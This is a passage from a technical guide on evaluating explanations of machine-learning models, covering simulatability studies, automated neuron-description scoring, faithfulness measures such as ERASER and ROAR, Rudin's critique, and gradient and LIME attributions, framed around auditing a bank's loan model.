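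Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its outputs. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, worse than those who saw none. The largest gap in average error between groups was $129,000, when the average apartment sold for $1.2 million. Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. For ordinary apartments, participants would have done well to follow the model closely, but those who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than those who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden.

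The experiments also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million. The model's weights showed the cause of the mistake, yet in the first two experiments participants who could see the weights corrected it less than those who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
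|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Participants guessed the model's output, saw it, then gave their own price | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing; half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no difference found with it |

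Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They also suggest that participants who saw no weights wrongly assumed the model would take the layout into account, so they guessed a lower price and then stayed near that guess. The fourth experiment supports the distraction explanation, because a one-line warning removed the disadvantage.

The participants were laypeople doing a short task with a simple model, and a trained auditor with a week might do better. But the results show that a model can pass a simulatability test and still leave its users worse at noticing errors. If a bank shows that its loan officers can predict a model's scores, an auditor shouldn't infer that the officers would catch the model's mistakes.

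### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested post-hoc explanations of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two students took 39 tests between them and gave 2,166 usable responses.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. Any improvement could be credited to the explanations. The counterfactual test asked students to predict what the network would do with an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the network was wrong on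 half of them, which meant students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

The students tried five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model near one input with a linear model. Anchor finds a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. A prototype method shows the most similar stored example, and a decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that flips the output. The fifth combined the other four.

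Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the level they used, so the two significant results are modest evidence. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods may help.

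Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve the students' predictions. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is compatible with no relationship. If a bank surveys its customers and most like its explanations, it has measured the plausibility of those explanations.

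An accurate explanation can be unhelpful for predicting how a model responds to a changed input. In one example, the network rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. When Hase and Bansal replaced several words, including "bittersweet", the output changed to negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contained the word, so it gave students no guidance about the edited one. Students were shown explanations of various kinds, and only 7 of their 13 responses were right. Likewise, an applicant who is told that an income below £15,000 always leads to refusal does not learn whether she would be accepted with a higher income.

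Other early results were mixed. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one study in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it, and another in which people could predict a model's output from certain text explanations alone. Its own experiment alternated practice and testing because some of Hase and Bansal's students had struggled to remember what they had learned. All these experiments used models far simpler than today's language models, so their percentages should not be applied to current models.

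Human tests are slow, and one alternative is to replace the participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to do the participants' task and compared their results with those of real people, including Hase and Bansal's students. The algorithms did better with explanations that helped people than with explanations that did not. This makes them useful for discarding poor explanations early, but they are not equivalent to people, since an algorithm may exploit a pattern in an explanation that no reader would notice.

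### Automated scores for descriptions of neurons

Language models now do the same job for descriptions of neurons, which are far too numerous for people to test one by one. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the network on a large body of text and record one neuron's activation at every token.
2. A language model reads passages where the activation is high and writes a short description, such as "words about mortgages".
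3. A second language model receives the description and some further passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
4. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones, commonly by computing their correlation. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score near 0 means that the description was no help.

Automated scoring of neuron descriptions is forward simulation with a language model, rather than a person, making the predictions. A high score shows that the description contains enough information for that model to predict the neuron's activations on text like that used in the test. It doesn't show that a person could make the same predictions, or that descriptions of neurons in a network with random weights would score lower.

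A high score can also hide rare behaviour. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a neuron in a lender's language model has an activation of 10 on fifty words about mortgages and on two surnames common in one ethnic group, and 0 on everything else. The description "words about mortgages" correctly predicts the activation on every token except the two surnames. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is therefore 0.98, even though an auditor looking for discrimination would care most about those surnames.

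Most descriptions of this kind also cover only what makes a neuron fire, not what it then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the word "John". It does this on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

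Low scores are ambiguous too. The neuron may have no short description, the first language model may have missed a good one, or the second may have failed to apply it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses more demanding tests on a recent Qwen language model. A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is still fairly easy, because a description as loose as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text, though not from passages about Utah. In a second test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then substituted activations simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The second test is more informative than a correlation because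 it gives more weight to the activations that affect the output.

### The dispute over how many neurons are legible

Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, earlier started an automated scoring project at OpenAI. By his account, the project found in 2023 that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The networks, the tools and the criterion all changed between the two estimates.

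The best evidence that networks changed comes from an image model, InceptionV1. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable in a version with some later design improvements but the same size and training data. He also thinks weak tools made the original look less interpretable than it was, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

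The tools also improved, and some of the apparent confusion in neurons turned out to come from flaws in the tools. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but the software missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

The change of criterion is the hardest to assess. Counting poles separately changes the result by itself, because a neuron that is positive for cats and negative for tax law has two jobs but only one per pole. The old measure also scored how well a description predicted activations, while the new one records whether a neuron has one main job, allowing for "small related offshoots". In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He regards this as ordinary generalisation,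 but someone stricter could count two jobs, one for spelling and one for meaning. The result also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes, and Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

Shone and Dunlap instead tested whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this standard, the "John" neuron has a single function, although it fires on unrelated inputs. Their result supports the view that neurons are cleaner than researchers had thought, but it does not measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90%. Researchers could find out how much each change contributed by applying the new tools and criterion to the 2023 model, and the old scoring procedure to Qwen3-32B.

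A further objection concerns the text on which researchers study the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory's value lies in predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. An explanation should also be more informative than reading the prompt.

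This is a request for evidence rather than a counterexample, but it matters a great deal for audits because a hidden aim might appear only on unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues partly answer it. They used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions hold beyond the sampled text. But text written to fit a description is unlikely to reveal a second function that the description omits.

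A network may not be legible even if most of its neurons are. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied at each step, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Within each of the four families of conventional design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at ten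 a minute would take a person about 477 hours for a single token. In Lipton's terms, such a model might be decomposable, but nobody could simulate it.

Other researchers have been cautious about the larger claim. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible if Hilton's measures understood computation and Cammarata's measures neurons with a recognisable function. An auditor should therefore check what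 each percentage measures before using it.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose judging interpretability methods by three scientific standards instead of a single score. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and the finding holds when the data changes. It is predictive if it leads to correct expectations about untested cases.

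Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that fires for all of them might be tracking the profession, which would suggest bias, or the person's gender, which would not. Only data that include women doctors, or men in other jobs, can show which it is tracking.

Lee and colleagues apply the three standards to four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, probes, concept bottleneck models and attention. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, then base their output on those concepts. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a language model draws on different tokens.

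| Verdicts of Lee and colleagues | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" partly because evidence suggests that the features they find depend on their training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

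The verdicts are coarse, because the same method can support good and bad claims. For example, "this probe detects ethnicity" is vague, but "this probe will identify the ethnicity of at least 80% of next month's applicants" is a prediction the bank could get wrong. An auditor would do better to apply the three standards to each claim than to accept or reject a whole family of methods.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should also judge interpretability work by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and whether those decisions turn out well. They call for comparisons with simpler methods, citing a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. In an audit, the decision is whether to accept the company's claim.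 An experiment could test this by giving two groups of auditors the same models, some with planted faults, and providing explanations to only one group. If that group did not reach the right verdict more often, the explanations would have failed this test, even if they scored well on the other measures.

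## Faithfulness: whether an explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what a model does or computes. An explanation can please people and help them predict a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model works, so anyone who treats an explanation as evidence needs to know how faithful it is.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, a developer could train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a finished classifier. The generator's sentences would sound sensible, but nothing would make them match how the classifier works. A judge who receives a prediction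 of reoffending would be suspicious of a clumsy explanation but could mistake a plausible one for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

They conclude that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, since anyone able to do so would already understand the model. Researchers also should not score explanations against the evidence that people consider correct, because a model may use other evidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the hypothetical example of a model that recognises a car partly from the road. A heat map that highlights the road would be faithful to that model but would score badly against an outline of the car. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*,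 makes a similar point about medical scans. A heat map that overlaps more closely with a tumour locates it better, but the classifier may not be relying on the tumour any more than before.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Asking about regions is especially useful to an auditor. If an explanation of a loan model is accurate for salaried applicants but poor for self-employed ones, the auditor can still use it for the salaried group, provided someone has established where it fails.

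### Matching outputs and matching computation

An explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that produce them. Suppose one bank's network adds a fixed amount to the risk score for each postcode. Another bank's network uses the postcode to estimate the applicant's probability of belonging to an ethnic group, then adds an amount that depends on that estimate. With suitable weights, the two networks' scores match for every possible applicant. The statement "our network does not infer ethnicity" is then true of only the first network, but no test that uses only inputs and outputs can tell the two apart.

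Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an assumption that rules this case out, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They set the assumption out without defending it, and the two networks are a counterexample. Most of the common measures check outputs only. They are suited to a claim such as "this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income", and much less suited to claims about inner workings. (Researchers who propose a circuit inside a network face the same question about the steps.)

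### Agreement with a surrogate

When the explanation is itself a model, such as a short rule list fitted to imitate a network, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two agree. If *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are the decisions of the original and the surrogate on applicant *x*, then over *n* applicants

fidelity = (number of applicants with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a loan model on 95% of 10,000 applicants, leaving 500 disagreements. If 300 of those fall in one group of 600 people, agreement within that group is only 50%, no better than a coin toss. Agreement among the other 9,400 applicants is 97.9%, and there are so many of them that the overall figure stays high despite the surrogate's failure in the smaller group.

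The disagreements may also all be of one kind, with the surrogate approving cases that the model refuses. If the model refuses 400 of the 600 and the surrogate refuses only 100 of those 400, the surrogate's refusal rate for the group is 17%, while the model's is 67%. A regulator who studied the surrogate would see no sign of how the model treats the group.

A trivial explanation can also have high fidelity. If the model accepts 95% of applicants, the rule "accept everyone" has a fidelity of 95% and explains none of the refusals. Reporting fidelity separately for refusals, acceptances and each group solves much of this problem, but only for groups that someone thinks to check.

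### Removing the words that matter

Many explanations are not models and make no predictions of their own. They mark some words in a text, or score every word or pixel. Researchers usually test such explanations by removing parts of the input and watching the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two measures for marked words. If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for its original answer and *R* is the set of marked words, then

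comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*),

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone).

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the marked words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the model's confidence depends heavily on the marked words. The sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so those words alone nearly reproduce the output. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap.

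An explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. If a film review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, an explanation that marks only "dreadful" will have a small sufficiency gap and almost no comprehensiveness.

For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. These are their figures for a neural network that classified film reviews. The first column shows how well each method's scores agree with the passages people had marked.

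| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three real methods by agreement with people reverses their ranking by comprehensiveness. This doesn't hold on every data set, since LIME agreed best with people on two of the six others, but it shows that plausibility can be a poor guide to faithfulness.

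Petsiuk and colleagues use a similar idea for images. They remove pixels from the most to the least important, according to the explanation, and plot the probability of the original answer against the fraction removed. They also run the process in the other direction, restoring the most important pixels first. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

deletion = ∫₀¹ *p*(*x* without its top fraction *t*) d*t*,

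insertion = ∫₀¹ *p*(only the top fraction *t* of *x*) d*t*.

A good explanation should have a low deletion score, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A researcher who removes a pixel has to put something in its place, and the choice affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon, so they restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image. When deleting pixels, they filled the gaps with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. Akter warns that the fill-in, the regions and the order of removal can all change the outcome, and treats the scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on.

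The deeper problem is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. The bank has no records of applicants with a large mortgage and zero income, so the network's score for such a person may be arbitrary. If the output changes, the cause could be either the missing information or how unusual the input is.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. The classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the loss of information in them.

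Their remedy, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), alters the training images and the test images in the same way and trains a new model before measuring:

ROAR(*t*) = test accuracy of a new model trained and tested on images without their top fraction *t*.

Lower accuracy under ROAR is better, because it suggests that the explanation found the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all twelve useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed. On real photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

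A drawback of retraining is that the test then evaluates a different model. Suppose a bank's network uses annual income and ignores monthly income, although the form asks for both, so an explanation that picks out annual income is correct. If researchers delete that column and retrain, the new network can use monthly income instead. Accuracy then barely changes, and the correct explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop appears once all the duplicates are gone.

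Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, identified a more serious fault by blurring finished heat maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score under ROAD, a variant meant to fix some of ROAR's weaknesses, in 78 of 81. Many of the differences were small.

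The likely reason is that blurred maps mark compact patches, and removing a patch from a photograph destroys more of an object than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On a data set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining gave an accuracy of 71%, while removing a random rectangle of the same area gave 28%. A method could therefore beat the random ranking just by marking compact areas.

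Another solution is to prepare the model during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and if those changes are valid. For masking, a change is valid if the model was trained on masked text. Such training removes the doubt about unfamiliar inputs, but it does not help an auditor whose client has already deployed a model trained only on complete application forms.

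### When the measures disagree

In the film-review figures, attention has a smaller sufficiency gap than gradients, but gradients have higher comprehensiveness. The differences are small, yet the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity applies to feature scores φ and averages the squared error in what they predict. For a change δ subtracted from the input, the error is

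φ·δ − [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* − δ)],

the predicted fall in the output minus the actual fall.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different statements. A set of marked words might mean that the output depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it, and the explanation doesn't specify which. Each measure therefore depends on choices about how to alter the inputs, what counts as a good response to them, and how to combine the results. On this view, researchers should stop looking for the one correct measure and justify each choice by how people will use the explanation.

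Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, which state the "principal reasons" for refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points to each of the two linked factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

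But correcting either linked factor alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting anything on the notice. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight.

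Shanklin and colleagues leave that choice open, but they conclude that the comparison profile should lie close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. A company that reports a faithfulness score to an auditor should therefore disclose what it altered, what it used for comparison, and why those choices suit the claim.

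### Tests with a known answer

Researchers could check the measures directly against explanations known to be true, but they rarely have such explanations for ordinary models. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. They also report that studies of the metrics consistently found many widely used ones to be unreliable and unstable across experiments.

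One way to test explanations against a known answer is to build the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted neural networks, so the correct feature scores are known from the design. Artificial data alone would not be enough, because a trained network may learn a different rule from the one that generated the data, fitting it equally well with different features.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead design inputs from which they can remove a part cleanly. For example, they can take the wings away from an artificial picture of a bird without leaving a grey hole. They define the true importance of a part *S* as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*). They extend the approach from colour pictures to black-and-white images, tables and time series. Nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations on these tests. The design deals with the problem of unfamiliar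 inputs, but it still measures "true" importance by removing one part at a time, so the beak and the wings would both score zero if either alone were enough to identify the bird.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures for explanations that language models give in words. They edited what a model takes to be true, producing two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both versions should answer no, one because it has Berlin as the capital and the other because it has London. The Berlin explanation is faithful to the first version and the London explanation is not. The score of a faithfulness measure *F*, which they call its diagnosticity, is

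*D*(*F*) = share of pairs in which *F* rates the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one.

Guessing would score 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four tasks with two language models, and found that all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures with continuous scores did better than those that return only "faithful" or "unfaithful". The formula may partly explain this difference, since it counts ties as failures and yes-or-no measures produce many ties. The known answers are also less certain than those of a handcrafted network, because in the main experiments the researchers made the edits through the prompt, wrote explanations to match, and assumed that the model used the edited fact. Even so, a measure that cannot distinguish Berlin from London in such simple cases is weak evidence about a long answer from a deployed model.

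### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that better measures would not solve the problem, because explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, so people could use the explanation to make the decisions and wouldn't need the original. An explanation worth having alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a user who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

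A surrogate may give nearly the same outputs as a model and still use the wrong features. Rudin's main example is the prediction of rearrest. Most rearrest models use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate one fairly accurately with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the model never uses race.

Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be non-linear. If risk falls with age along a curve, a linear model will misjudge risk at some ages, and including race can partly compensate for the error if the racial groups have different age profiles.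 Rudin argues only that the linear model could not show that COMPAS uses race, without claiming to know that COMPAS ignores it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

The argument is sound for explanations meant to replace the whole model, but narrower ones can be exactly true. "With £4,000 more income this applicant would have got the loan" may be entirely correct, even though it is incomplete and doesn't come close to reproducing the network. The point about the wrong 10% also depends on not knowing where the errors are, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure faithfulness by region.

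They also warn against calling a model inherently interpretable without verifying the claim. Researchers had described attention weights this way until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. This objection doesn't apply to a three-rule list, because applying the rules is the model's entire computation, but it does apply to a large network with one readable component.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful but points out that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes taking the reasoning away from the language model. Experts would write down the relevant variables and their dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram with explicit probabilities, and the language model would only translate between text and the diagram. For a benefits claim, the variables might include income and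 residency. The record of reasoning would be faithful by construction, apart from the translation, which Leonelli describes as the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misread a claimant's income, the record would accurately show a calculation based on the wrong number.

### A defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations are useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. Human experts also give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgements, and people still rely on those reasons. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false. In one experiment the paper cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system came with heat maps than when it didn't. The heat maps made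 them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which the paper counts as a functional understanding of the model. The paper adds that doctors can use explanations, together with information about a system's reliability and design, to justify their own decisions.

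The evidence is mixed. Other experiments found that explanations made people more likely to defer to a machine, or made human-AI teams perform worse.

Better decisions by users also do not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions. Every explanation would still be false, because the highlighted text played no part in the answer. This might not matter much in a hospital, where the aim is to find the lesion. But an auditor cannot infer from better decisions that a bank's account of its model is true. The evidence on functional understanding is more relevant, because people who can predict how outputs change have learned something true about the model's behaviour,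 though not necessarily about its computation.

### From the model to the world

Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Scientists often use such explanations to draw conclusions about how the phenomenon the model predicts works, but Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that these conclusions do not follow, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

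A faithful explanation of a model may not explain what happens in the world. Lipton describes a pneumonia model for which a faithful explanation would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, although treatment, not asthma, protected those patients. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that researchers check it against existing theory, independent evidence or new experiments.

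The same limit applies to a bank whose network predicts defaults well. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that more years in the current job lower the risk score. The bank can correctly tell an applicant that another two years in the job would bring the score below the threshold, but it can't conclude that staying would make the applicant more likely to repay, because people who keep their jobs may differ in other ways from people who leave.

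## Feature attribution: what importance scores tell and leave out

A statement such as "another two years in the job would bring your score below the threshold" describes one change to one application. A bank may instead offer a chart with a bar for each feature *j*, whose length is usually the score φⱼ from a feature attribution method. You often can't conclude from a long bar that changing the feature would change the output a lot, even when the software has computed the score correctly. The meaning of a score depends on how the method defines importance, and the three most common methods define it differently.

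### Gradients

The simplest score is the slope of the output as one feature changes and the others stay the same:

φⱼ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ.

If the slope for income is −0.012 per thousand pounds, a small rise in income lowers the risk score at that rate. Someone with white-box access can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. If they can only query the model, they can approximate each slope by changing that feature slightly and running the model again.

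The formula does not specify the units of the inputs. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds makes its slope a thousand times smaller, so ranking income against years in the job requires deciding how many pounds count as much as a year. A slope also describes only the effect of small changes to the input. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes max(0, 2 × debts − income), with amounts in thousands of pounds, both slopes are zero for an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, yet another £10,000 of debt would raise the value to 10.

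Integrated Gradients is a variant that adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input:

φⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα.

These scores sum to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, so they divide the whole difference between the two outputs among the features. The user has to choose the baseline *x′*, which for images is often a black picture. For loans, a baseline of all zeros describes an applicant with no debts, no income and an age of zero, and it isn't clear what a comparison with that applicant means.

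### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only queries. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies *z* of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model *g* with at most *K* features by making Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible. Its coefficients are the scores.

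The width σ determines what counts as nearby, and changing it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a risk score falls by 3 percentage points for each extra year of a loan's length up to five years, then rises by 1 point for each further year. For an applicant who wants a six-year loan, a line fitted to the scores at five, six and seven years rises by 1 point a year, while one fitted to the scores at two, six and ten years falls by half a point a year. Both lines summarise the same function, but only the first is useful if the applicant is considering seven years instead.

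The random copies also add some noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it. They also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested reporting how well the line fits the copies, and an auditor who receives LIME scores should ask for that figure.

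### Shapley values

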